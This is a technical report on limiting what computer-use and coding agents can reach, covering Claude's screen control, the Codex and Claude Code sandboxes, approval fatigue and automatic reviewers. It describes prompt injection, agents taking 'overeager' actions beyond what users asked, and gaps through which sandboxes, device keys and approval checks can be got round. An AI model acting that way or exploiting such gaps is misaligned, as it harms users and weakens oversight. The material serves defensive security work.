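# Limiting what computer-use agents can reach: permissions, device access and activity records

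## How computer-use agents act, and why ordinary permissions fit them badly

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking, typing, handling files or running commands. People use these agents for office chores, software testing and background research. An agent usually has all the permissions of the person who started it, including access to their files and signed-in accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA have all built software that gives an agent fewer permissions and records what it does. How much this software can do depends on how the agent acts on the computer and what the operating system already controls.

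### From screenshot to click

The model never touches the computer directly. Between the two stands the agent runtime, the program that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by the company's Claude models, sets out the loop:

1. The runtime sends the model the user's task and a list of tools that the model may request. Claude's set for the screen has 17, among them screenshot, left click, scroll and type.
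2. The model asks for a screenshot. The runtime captures the display and sends back the image.
3. The model picks a point in the image and requests a click there, for instance 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. Or it requests some typing, which goes to whatever field has the keyboard focus.
4. The runtime performs the action and supplies a new screenshot, on which the model bases its next request.
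5. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the runtime reaches a preset number of rounds.

A click request contains only two screen coordinates and, at most, a modifier key such as Shift. It doesn't identify the button or app being clicked, or include a reason for the click. The model can also send several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so a single reply can complete a multi-step operation. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to place the check before each action.

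Computer-use agents can act through more than the screen. Anthropic's introductory example gives Claude a text editor and a shell, a program that runs typed commands, as well as a pointer and keyboard. Some agents hardly need a screen. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime gathers the user's message, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools. The model then calls a weather service, and a second call writes the file. The paper is about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, and similar programs. These agents work across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web accounts, and they hold the passwords and access keys for all of it. They can get more tools from an MCP server,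 a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Some agents also write new tools for themselves as they work.

An agent may also be able to reach devices connected to the computer. Apple's macOS 27 user guide, which includes *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, lists features for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, copying and pasting between the two, and using the phone as a webcam. If the owner has set these up, whoever controls the Mac's pointer can also operate the phone, and nothing in the feature list indicates that software can't do the same.

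### Rights by account and by app

Operating systems grant rights mainly by user account. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it, and a program runs under the account of the person who starts it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains that rights are assigned to accounts because administrators have to keep these lists up to date. They can do that for people, who join and leave infrequently, but not for running programs, which start and stop all day. An administrator can create an account for one particular program, and Windows now offers this for agents, but the paper points out that this still does not separate one run of the program from the next. An agent with its own account therefore has the same rights on every job.

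Phones introduced a second layer of permissions, granted app by app, and desktop systems have adopted it. Apple's *Control what you share on Mac* explains that an app asks for permission the first time it tries to use something protected, and that the owner can later change the answer for files and folders, location, camera or microphone. Screen recording has a separate switch for each app, as Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* describes. Controlling the pointer and keyboard also has a separate switch for each app, under a permission called Accessibility. Apple warns that an app with this permission also gains access to contacts, calendar and other information.

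MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported that Apple's test version made owners renew screen recording permissions every month, after weekly requests had annoyed them. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) describes a plan for Windows to ask users, as phones do, before an app can use protected data or hardware, and to let them withdraw consent later. Windows would also record each decision for review, and Microsoft expects AI agents to meet higher standards of transparency, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent*.

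An agent that works a Mac through the screen needs permission to record the screen and control input. Those two permissions undercut many of the others, because per-app permissions rest on the assumption that a person does the clicking. The camera setting, for example, applies to the app that opens the camera, so an agent denied camera access can still press the record button in a video app that has it.

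### Least privilege, ambient authority and prompt injection

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* named the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should have only the rights that the present job needs. The paper gives two reasons. Fewer rights limit the damage from an accident or error, and when someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Ordinary permissions fall short of this rule because they are tied to accounts and apps rather than jobs. That works tolerably when each program does roughly one thing. A calculator, for example, never needs the camera. But an agent is one program that does whatever the user asks next, so neither its account nor its name gives much indication of the job.

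An agent instead has ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds because of who started it, whether or not the job needs them. Miller and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a program opens a file on Unix, for example, it names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

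The classic accident of this kind happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. In Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*|

A company's compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system's check worked as its designers intended and confirmed that the compiler could write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

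Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It gives outsiders another way to act with the user's authority. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's own. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the old computing practice of storing code and data in the same place, which language models take further because any text may steer them.

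Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that agents have to follow some of the text they come across. A blanket ban on outside instructions would not work, because an agent that ignored a tool's manual, for example, could not use the tool. They distinguish a useful change of plan from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

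### The invoice and the "Send" button

Two clerks might share an office computer and a single Windows account, with a mail program open all day because suppliers send their invoices as attachments. One clerk asks an agent to open the week's invoices and copy the totals into a spreadsheet. The other clerk has left a half-finished, angry reply to a supplier on the screen. Partway through the job, the agent clicks "Send", perhaps because it misread the screenshot or mistook a sentence in an invoice for an instruction.

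The runtime, which runs under the clerks' account, calls a Windows function that inserts a mouse event into the ordinary stream of input. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* documents such a function and one permission check on it. The receiving program's integrity level, a rank that Windows gives to running programs, must be no higher than the sender's. Ordinary office programs share a rank, so the click passes this check. Raymond Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, calls the function a back door into the mechanism that the mouse and keyboard drivers use, and explains that it has no information about what will happen to the input. Other parts of Windows determine which window is under the pointer. The mail program receives the click, matches its position to a button, and sends the letter with the program's own saved password, so the network traffic is that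 of a mail program sending mail.

Windows does preserve one difference between a person's click and a program's. Microsoft's reference page for low-level mouse events describes a flag that marks software-generated clicks as "injected". A rule blocking injected clicks would have protected the letter, but it would also have prevented the agent from clicking anywhere in the spreadsheet.

On Friday the clerk asks the agent to mail the finished spreadsheet to the manager. The agent attaches the file and clicks "Send". The account, runtime, mail program, integrity level and flag are the same as before, and even the coordinates may match. A rule about accounts has to allow both clicks or refuse both. So does a rule about apps, because the agent needs the mail program to get the invoices. If the invoices had come in a folder, an app allowlist that left out the mail program would have been enough.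 An allowlist is too coarse when a job needs one function of an app and must not touch another. Looking up the label of the button under the pointer, as screen readers do, would not distinguish the clicks either, because the label is "Send" on both days.

The activity records also contain little detail. Anthropic's sample logging code stores each action's name, parameters and result, in this case a left click, a pair of coordinates and an acknowledgement. The sent-mail folder shows a letter from the office. To learn that the agent sent it, someone has to match the time of the click to the time of the letter and check the screenshot, if the runtime kept it.

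### Why the rights for a job are hard to write down

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, for which least privilege works passably well. An app's developer builds it for a fairly fixed set of tasks and picks the permissions it will request. An analyst can read the code and check whether the app needs those permissions.

An agent has no such program to read. The model chooses its actions as it goes, and the runtime's code is the same whether the agent copies totals or empties a mailbox, so reading that code would show that the agent can click but not what it will do. Skills, which are saved instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task, look more like programs, but they don't fully determine the agent's actions. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

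There is also no developer who knows the job in advance and can write the policy, the list of files, network addresses, programs and devices that the agent may use. The only specification is the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example in which the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and denies it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write, but it may need to read other issues that this one refers to. Software could derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent's working text now includes what strangers wrote on the page, and some of that could lead the software to widen the policy. Wiping the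 text first is safe but loses the work so far. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that handwritten rules become outdated as soon as the plan changes.

A one-sentence request can leave out what an agent is allowed to do. The clerk mentions invoices and a spreadsheet but not mail, which the agent must read but must not send.

The third thing a click lacks is a typed tool call, a request with named parts of a fixed kind. A call to send mail, for example, states the recipient, the subject and the attachment, so a rule can compare the recipient with a list. A rule can do little with a click's two coordinates, and Anthropic's sample safety check for clicks tests only whether the point lies on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle, and warn that rules at too high a level may have nothing concrete to enforce. They describe a system for browsers,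 ceLLMate, that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website, since these carry the meaning of an action whatever the agent clicked to cause it. In webmail, sending an email would appear as a separate request. However, the method needs information from the website's developers and does not carry over directly to a desktop mail program.

The lack of a fixed program doesn't by itself rule out least privilege, since browsers have run unknown code from strangers for decades. Christodorescu and colleagues make this comparison but note that a browser knows which address a script came from and can confine it accordingly, whereas an agent has no dependable record of where an instruction came from and no firm boundary around it. That seems right, and it means that agents lack the mechanisms for least privilege, though nothing in principle prevents it. The lack of typed calls is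 a problem for actions on the screen, but less so elsewhere. File edits and calls to an MCP server arrive with names and arguments, and shell commands at least arrive as text that a rule can examine, which is a good reason to keep an agent off the screen whenever another route will do the job.

### Four places for a limit

A limit on an agent can be set in the model, the agent runtime or the operating system, or by running the agent on a separate machine.

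The model receives the clerk's request, so it is the natural place to judge whether anyone wanted the letter sent. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions. It also adds classifiers, which automatically scan screenshots for such instructions and prompt the model to verify that an instruction came from the user. But training can't guarantee that the model will resist every time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Anthropic tells developers to keep Claude isolated from sensitive data even when the classifiers are on.

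Every request passes through the agent runtime before anything happens, so the runtime is the obvious place to withhold a tool or ask the clerk to confirm. A question before each click would have caught the letter if the clerk was still reading the questions by the fortieth invoice. The runtime is also a weak place to put access controls. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, and in all four the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who subverts the text-processing code has therefore also got past the file controls.

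A sandbox is a boundary around what a program can reach, and the operating system can enforce it even if the model and the agent runtime both go wrong. Much of the software that companies put around agents relies on a sandbox. This report calls such software a wrapper. It runs outside the agent runtime, decides what the agent may reach, and records what the agent does. The reason to build wrappers, according to Pirch and colleagues, is that adding security to an existing agent from within is difficult and error-prone. Sandboxing works well for files and network addresses but not for a "Send" button, for the reasons shown in the example of the two clerks.

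Running an agent on a separate machine, physical or virtual, changes which files and programs are there for it to reach. Anthropic's reference version of computer use provides part of this separation. It gives the agent its own display, desktop and office programs inside a container, which is lighter than a separate machine and shares the core of the host's operating system. If the clerk copies the invoices to a separate machine with no mail program, the agent has no "Send" button to click, and the angry letter stays on the other computer. Somebody then has to copy the invoices in and the spreadsheet out every week. The clerk can avoid this work by signing the agent in to the office mailbox, but that gives the agent a "Send" button, and Anthropic warns that signing in increases the risk from prompt injection.

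## Claude's screen control on company computers

Office workers will mostly encounter Claude's screen control as a feature of its desktop app, which Anthropic calls computer use. It runs on the employee's own computer and uses the apps there, so it lacks the protection of a separate machine. Anthropic released the first preview to individual subscribers on 23 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*). Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* that the company opened a beta version to its Team and Enterprise plans for organisations on 20 November. Customers are getting access gradually.

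Claude uses the screen only as a last resort, according to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's office-work agent. Claude first looks for a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a web browser, and then the desktop. Fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while doing it through the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. A connector's calls are also easier to check against rules than clicks are. But the order is only a preference, and Claude may use the screen whenever it has no other tool for the task.

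### The controls, from owner to employee

Computer use is off in every organisation until an Owner or Primary Owner, the plan's top administrators, turns it on. It also requires the "unified Claude experience", which merges ordinary chat with Cowork. Tasks started with the older "Cowork" option can't use the screen, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The unified experience became generally available to Enterprise customers in October, as announced in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience* gives 1 December as the date it turns on by default for Team customers, unless an owner has chosen to keep it off. Even then, an owner has to turn on screen control separately.

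On a Team plan, the owner's switch applies to everyone. An Enterprise owner can limit computer use to certain custom roles, which Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes as sets of permissions that grant or restrict particular features. A firm could give screen control to the accounts department and withhold it from people who handle personnel files. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, warns that a role set to "All capabilities" gains each new capability when Anthropic releases it, without notice. An owner who set up such a role months before turning on computer use could therefore give it to more people than intended.

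Administrators can also restrict which apps Claude can use, either with an allowlist, which permits only the apps listed, or with a blocklist, which permits all apps except those listed. Faisal gives a password manager as an example of something to block outright. On the individual plans, users can keep their own blocklist, and Anthropic blocks some apps from the start, including trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps. For a company, an allowlist is safer because nobody has to foresee every program that staff might install, but someone must ask the administrator each time they need another app.

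IT departments can also keep computer use off on particular machines with a device-management key, a setting that the company's management software installs on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop*, the app's keys go in a configuration profile on a Mac and in the policy section of the system registry on Windows, where a setting for the whole machine overrides one for a single user.

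A key on the computer is useful because some of the settings that owners make online are tied to the account. Anthropic notes that several of its desktop controls don't apply when someone signs in with a personal account. If the switch for computer use works the same way, an employee with a personal subscription could use screen control on an office laptop even if the owner had turned it off, unless the laptop had the key. A different key can require people to sign in to the company's own organisation. Administrators need to keep the online settings and the computer's settings consistent, because when a desktop setting exists in both places, the one on the computer takes precedence, even if it is less strict.

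The employee makes the final decision, first by allowing access on the computer and then by approving each app when Claude first asks for it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approval gives Claude full control of most apps. Through the screen, however, Claude can view browsers but not operate them, and it can click but not type in terminals, where people enter shell commands. Apps with unusually wide reach trigger a warning, though the user can still approve them. One such app is Finder, the Mac's file manager. According to Anthropic, approving it lets Claude click anything on the desktop or in a Finder window.

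Some organisations can't turn computer use on at all. Faisal lists four kinds:

- those with a setup for HIPAA, the US law on health records
- those with settings for schools or for FERPA, the US law on student records
- those that manage their own encryption keys
- those with zero data retention for Claude Code, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep the content of sessions.

This is probably because computer use stores screenshots, which in a clinic or school would often show patients' or students' records. The merged version of Claude isn't yet available with zero data retention either, so those customers lack the prerequisite.

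### What one approval covers

Suppose a clerk approves the mail program so that Claude can open invoices. The approval covers everything the program can do in every mailbox that is signed in to it, so Claude can also send emails without asking again. In its safety advice for Cowork, Anthropic tells users to be especially cautious with computer use because this feature acts without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

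Connectors allow finer control over permissions. By default, people on business plans who use Cowork have to approve a connector's writing tools for each task. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 can read mail but can't send it unless an administrator separately enables the sending tools, which is the restriction the clerk needed. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have also been able to choose which of a connector's tools each role gets.

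Withholding the email-sending tool prevents Claude from sending mail only if the mail program is also off limits on the screen. Claude may use the screen when it lacks a tool for the job, so if the company leaves the mail program on the allowlist, Claude can still send mail through it, though more slowly. Connectors and apps are separate settings in Anthropic's instructions, and an administrator could easily miss the connection between them.

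An action in an approved app can also have effects outside it. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email, which may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link may have consequences, because the website receives a visit from a browser in which the employee may be signed in, and some links confirm a subscription or accept an invitation as soon as they open.

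### Gaps that Anthropic states

Anthropic says that computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Cowork runs code on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, but Claude clicks on the real desktop. The lists and prompts control which apps Claude may operate, but nothing limits what an app does in response to a click. If a sentence in an email leads Claude to give a command in an approved program, the program will carry it out as if the employee had given it.

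The app lists also don't cover Claude in Chrome (a browser extension), websites or remote desktops. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes separate lists of permitted and forbidden sites, which govern both the extension and the browser built into the desktop app. A company that wants to keep Claude out of its payroll system may therefore have to block the payroll app and the payroll website separately. Remote desktops are harder to control because a remote-desktop program shows another computer's screen in a window, and a password manager that the company has blocked on the laptop may be open in that window.

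Claude needs screenshots to find where to click, and Anthropic saves them with the chat. *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié* (Aubard, 2026), a French report on the launch, adds that the system that checks Claude's actions can see the latest screenshot and keep a copy in its own record. A screenshot of a customer's account may therefore be stored in two places, and deleting the chat may not remove both copies.

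A screenshot captures everything visible, whether or not the task requires it. Claude Code reduces this by hiding other apps while Claude controls the screen. The user's terminal window stays visible, but the software leaves it out of the screenshots. Hiding other apps doesn't remove unrelated information from the app Claude is using, such as the inbox a mail program displays beside an invoice. Anthropic advises people to close sensitive files and apps before they start.

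Deleting the screenshots would also have a drawback, since only a screenshot could have shown that the agent sent the angry letter. A company that uses the feature has to treat its chat histories as both evidence and confidential material, so it matters who can open them and how long the company keeps them.

Faisal quotes Anthropic's warning that the device-management key "isn't a lock". Anyone who can alter the app or reconfigure the machine can bypass it. Many employees have administrator rights on their own laptops and could do this, so the key will be most useful in companies that already withhold those rights from staff.

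### Person and agent on one machine

Until September 2026, Claude took over the pointer and keyboard when it used the screen, and the employee had to wait. Anthropic then introduced background operation for individual subscribers with Macs. *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Claude works in windows behind the ones the person is using, waits while the person is typing, and asks once per session before it takes the full screen. Background operation is the default on macOS 15 or later, but users can switch back to giving Claude full control. The business version of computer use also runs on macOS 14 and Windows, for which Anthropic's help page lists no background mode.

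When Claude works in the background, it doesn't compete with the person for the pointer, but the two still share an account, its files and its signed-in apps. If the clerk corrects a total while Claude is filling in the same column, waiting for a pause in the typing won't settle whose figure to keep. In Claude Code, Anthropic prevents two agents from controlling the screen at once. A session claims the computer with its first action on the screen and keeps the claim until the session ends, even if the task finished long before. No such lock exists between the agent and the person. Separating them takes something like the agent sessions Microsoft has built for Windows.

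Claude is harder to supervise when it works in background windows. Someone who watches it move the pointer can see a mistake coming and press Esc to stop it. In the background, Claude can send a letter while a clerk is reading something else. Anthropic still tells users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, but background operation is attractive because they don't have to. An employee can also start a task from the web or a phone, and the linked office computer then carries it out, perhaps with nobody in front of it.

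Activity records are also harder to interpret when Claude and the employee can use the computer at the same time. When only one of them could use it at a time, an investigator could match the time of a click to the time of a letter and be fairly sure who had sent it. If both are working under the same account at 10:15, the time is much weaker evidence, and the investigator depends on the screenshots.

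### The model's own resistance

Because there is no sandbox and the permissions are so broad, preventing harm depends a good deal on Claude declining to misuse apps it has permission to use. Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection and scans for it. It also trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files. But the company says that Claude may occasionally act outside these limits, and that users shouldn't rely on the training instead of blocking sensitive apps.

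Neither of Anthropic's two main help pages on Cowork and computer use gives a success rate for prompt injection, though the page for business plans calls the risk "non-zero". A single percentage would be of limited use because it depends heavily on the test method, including whether testers count one attempt or a hundred, whether the attacker can rewrite the text after each failure, whether the scanning software is on, and whether Claude is reading a screen or a connector's output.

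Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high overall risk. With an invented rate of 1% and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A persistent attacker who learns from failures would probably do better. A company can't change the model's rate, but it can partly control the number of attempts through the tasks it gives the agent. An agent that opens the office's incoming mail reads text from strangers every day, while one that copies figures between two internal spreadsheets rarely does.

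## Codex and Claude Code: limits on the commands an agent runs

Shell commands are easier to confine than clicks on a screen, because a command starts a new program, which the operating system can give fewer rights than the user has. Coding agents do much of their work through commands, such as installing packages and running tests on a developer's laptop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each have a sandbox for these commands.

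*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's sandbox runs commands on the user's machine within file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin explains that OpenAI doesn't rely on the model's training alone because running commands is risky and is one of the things Codex does most often. The sandbox lets Codex work with the developer's existing files and tools.

### One command, from request to refusal

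Suppose a developer at the clerks' firm asks Codex to fix the program that adds up the invoices, and the model generates commands to install a missing package and run the tests. The model runs in OpenAI's cloud, so it can only send these commands as text to the agent runtime on the laptop.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the usual mode, a command can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and it has no network access. If the project folder isn't under version control, which would let the developer restore earlier versions, Codex recommends a read-only mode instead.

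A few places inside the project folder stay read-only, including Codex's settings and the records of Git, the version-control program. This is probably because other programs act on those files later, outside the sandbox. A command that could edit Codex's settings might loosen the limits for the next session.

Next, the runtime translates the policy into restrictions that the operating system understands. The unofficial guide *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) notes that the rules are the same on every system but the mechanisms are entirely different:

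- **macOS:** Codex writes a profile for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, and starts the command under it.
- **Linux:** A program called bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the disk, in which everything is read-only except the project folder. A second mechanism, seccomp, filters the requests that the command can make to the core of the operating system.
- **Windows:** The command runs under a special local account with a restricted token, the object that tells Windows a program's identity and rights.

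Once the command starts, the operating system enforces the limits. They also apply to every program the command starts, so a test script can't escape them by launching Python. The operating system lets the installer write to the project folder but blocks it from contacting the website that hosts the package, whatever the reason for the request.

When a command fails, Codex checks the exit code and error messages for signs that the sandbox blocked it, according to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026), an unofficial guide that predates Bolin's account and has almost the same title. If Codex finds such signs, it requests approval to rerun the command with wider access.

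### The network proxy

A developer who is tired of these questions can turn on network access in the settings. By itself, this gives commands an unrestricted connection to the internet. A second setting sends their traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of rules. The combination is easy to get wrong, because the proxy setting does nothing unless network access is also on.

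The proxy's allowlist starts empty. If one rule permits an address and another denies it, the proxy blocks it, so a firm can allow all of a supplier's sites except the one for uploading files. Unless someone makes an exception, the proxy also blocks addresses on the laptop itself and on the office network, even when a permitted domain name resolves to one. This keeps a command from reaching an internal database through a harmless-looking domain name.

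For that check, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. The address could change between the check and the connection, and OpenAI says its precautions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. It advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to also enforce network limits at a lower layer.

### Why Windows needed separate accounts

Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Windows had several isolation features, but none suited a coding agent. AppContainer, for example, is designed for apps whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may run any program a developer has installed. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but it would have cut Codex off from the developer's files and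 tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.

The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox handled file changes well. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave that identity permission to write in the project folder. Windows then allowed a change only if both the developer and the sandbox identity had permission to make it.

The network block, which Wiesen calls "advisory", was weaker. OpenAI wanted a sandbox that anyone could install without administrator rights, which ruled out new firewall rules. It instead changed the settings that programs use to connect, so that ordinary tools would fail to reach the network. Malicious code could bypass those settings, and so would some harmless programs that had their own way of connecting.

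OpenAI decided to fix this with the firewall after all, but Windows Firewall couldn't single out the sandboxed commands. A rule for the Codex program would not have covered Git or Python when Codex started them. A rule for Python would have blocked the developer's own use of it, and a rule for the developer's account would have blocked everything. OpenAI therefore created two separate accounts for the commands, one with network access and one whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks entirely.

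This solution takes more work to install. An administrator has to approve the setup, and the new accounts need permission to read the developer's files, since Windows normally keeps users out of one another's folders. A small extra program has to start each command from inside the sandbox account.

### Company limits and requests for more access

A settings file on the laptop stores the developer's choices. Companies can override that file with what OpenAI calls managed requirements. They can restrict who or what reviews requests for wider access and replace part of an automatic reviewer's instructions. A company's network rules apply even if the developer hasn't turned on the proxy, but they can't open a connection that the sandbox blocks.

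Precedence matters because Codex also has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI labels it dangerous, but some developers use it anyway. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests frustrate users and drive them to give Codex full access. Limits that a developer can switch off may protect against the agent's mistakes, but they do little to stop an impatient developer from removing them.

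By default, the agent asks the developer for permission to go beyond the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, an alternative in which a second AI agent decides. The reviewer looks for attempts to send out private data, search for passwords, weaken security or destroy files. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, but high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and it must deny critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

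OpenAI notes that auto-review doesn't add writable folders or turn on the network for later commands. It also doesn't approve apps for Codex's own screen control, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, those requests still go to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would therefore have caused 240 times as many interruptions, though the ratio depends on the work and the settings. These figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

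### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox uses the same Apple and Linux mechanisms as Codex. Its coverage differs, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* makes clear.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at installation | On in the default mode | Off until someone turns it on |
| Files a command can change | Project and temporary folders, with some protected places | Project and temporary folders, with some protected places |
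| Files a command can read | Almost all | Most, including files that hold access keys |
| Network | Off, with an optional proxy | Through a proxy only, with an allowlist that starts empty |
| Ordinary Windows | Sandbox with separate accounts | No sandbox |

On a Windows computer, Claude Code's users can get the sandbox by running the program inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

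The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Several other parts of Claude Code run outside it:

- **File and web tools.** Claude has its own tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages, and these follow a separate set of permission rules.
- **Local MCP servers.** These programs run with the user's full access.
- **Hooks.** A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work, and it too has the user's full access.

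A company could therefore forbid sandboxed commands to read its payroll folder and still leave the folder open to Claude's reading tool, unless it also added a permission rule for that tool. The network allowlist also doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. In Codex, developers can use a dedicated command to place a program in the sandbox, and Bolin gives an MCP server as an example.

Some shell commands also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Users can list commands to exclude, and Claude can ask to run a command again without the sandbox, unless a strict mode turns that option off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can let a command run without those limits. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided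 this weakness by running the whole agent in a virtual machine.

### What the approval figures measure

Claude Code originally let Claude read files freely but asked for the user's permission before Claude changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each one. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

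Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says, and an attentive person would approve those, so neither percentage proves that people were careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Detecting fatigue requires knowing how often people approve requests they should have refused.

Anthropic tested this by showing people dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a website for software developers, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although people may behave differently in a test than with their own files at stake. Even early in a session, testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The format of the question may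 matter too. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

Anthropic also reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Someone who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16, and might pay more attention to each. But fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm, because switching off permissions entirely would have reduced prompts by 100%. The case for the sandbox depends on the limits that the operating system enforces without asking the user.

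However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the sandbox takes effort to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permissions. In this mode, an AI classifier judges Claude's actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, but Enterprise customers still have to choose it.

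Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they take effect. These are actions that go beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. The figure comes from 52 real examples, of which the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, according to the blog gu-log (2026), which cites Anthropic's results. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, and that assumes the examples are typical of what Claude does.

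The same results show that Anthropic accepted more missed actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. The first of the classifier's two stages, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%. In the later comparison with human testers, it stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. That is higher than the 83% of overeager actions it stopped earlier, but the two percentages come from different sets of examples, so the increase doesn't show that the classifier improved.

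The comparison favours automatic review over a person clicking through prompts, but it doesn't make automatic review a substitute for a sandbox. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, points out that such checks still rely on a model judging each action correctly. The classifier can be useful for actions that have to leave the sandbox, where a fixed rule would be too crude.

### Settings that took effect too early

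Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways code could run before users answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and the project's settings included a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before asking about trust.

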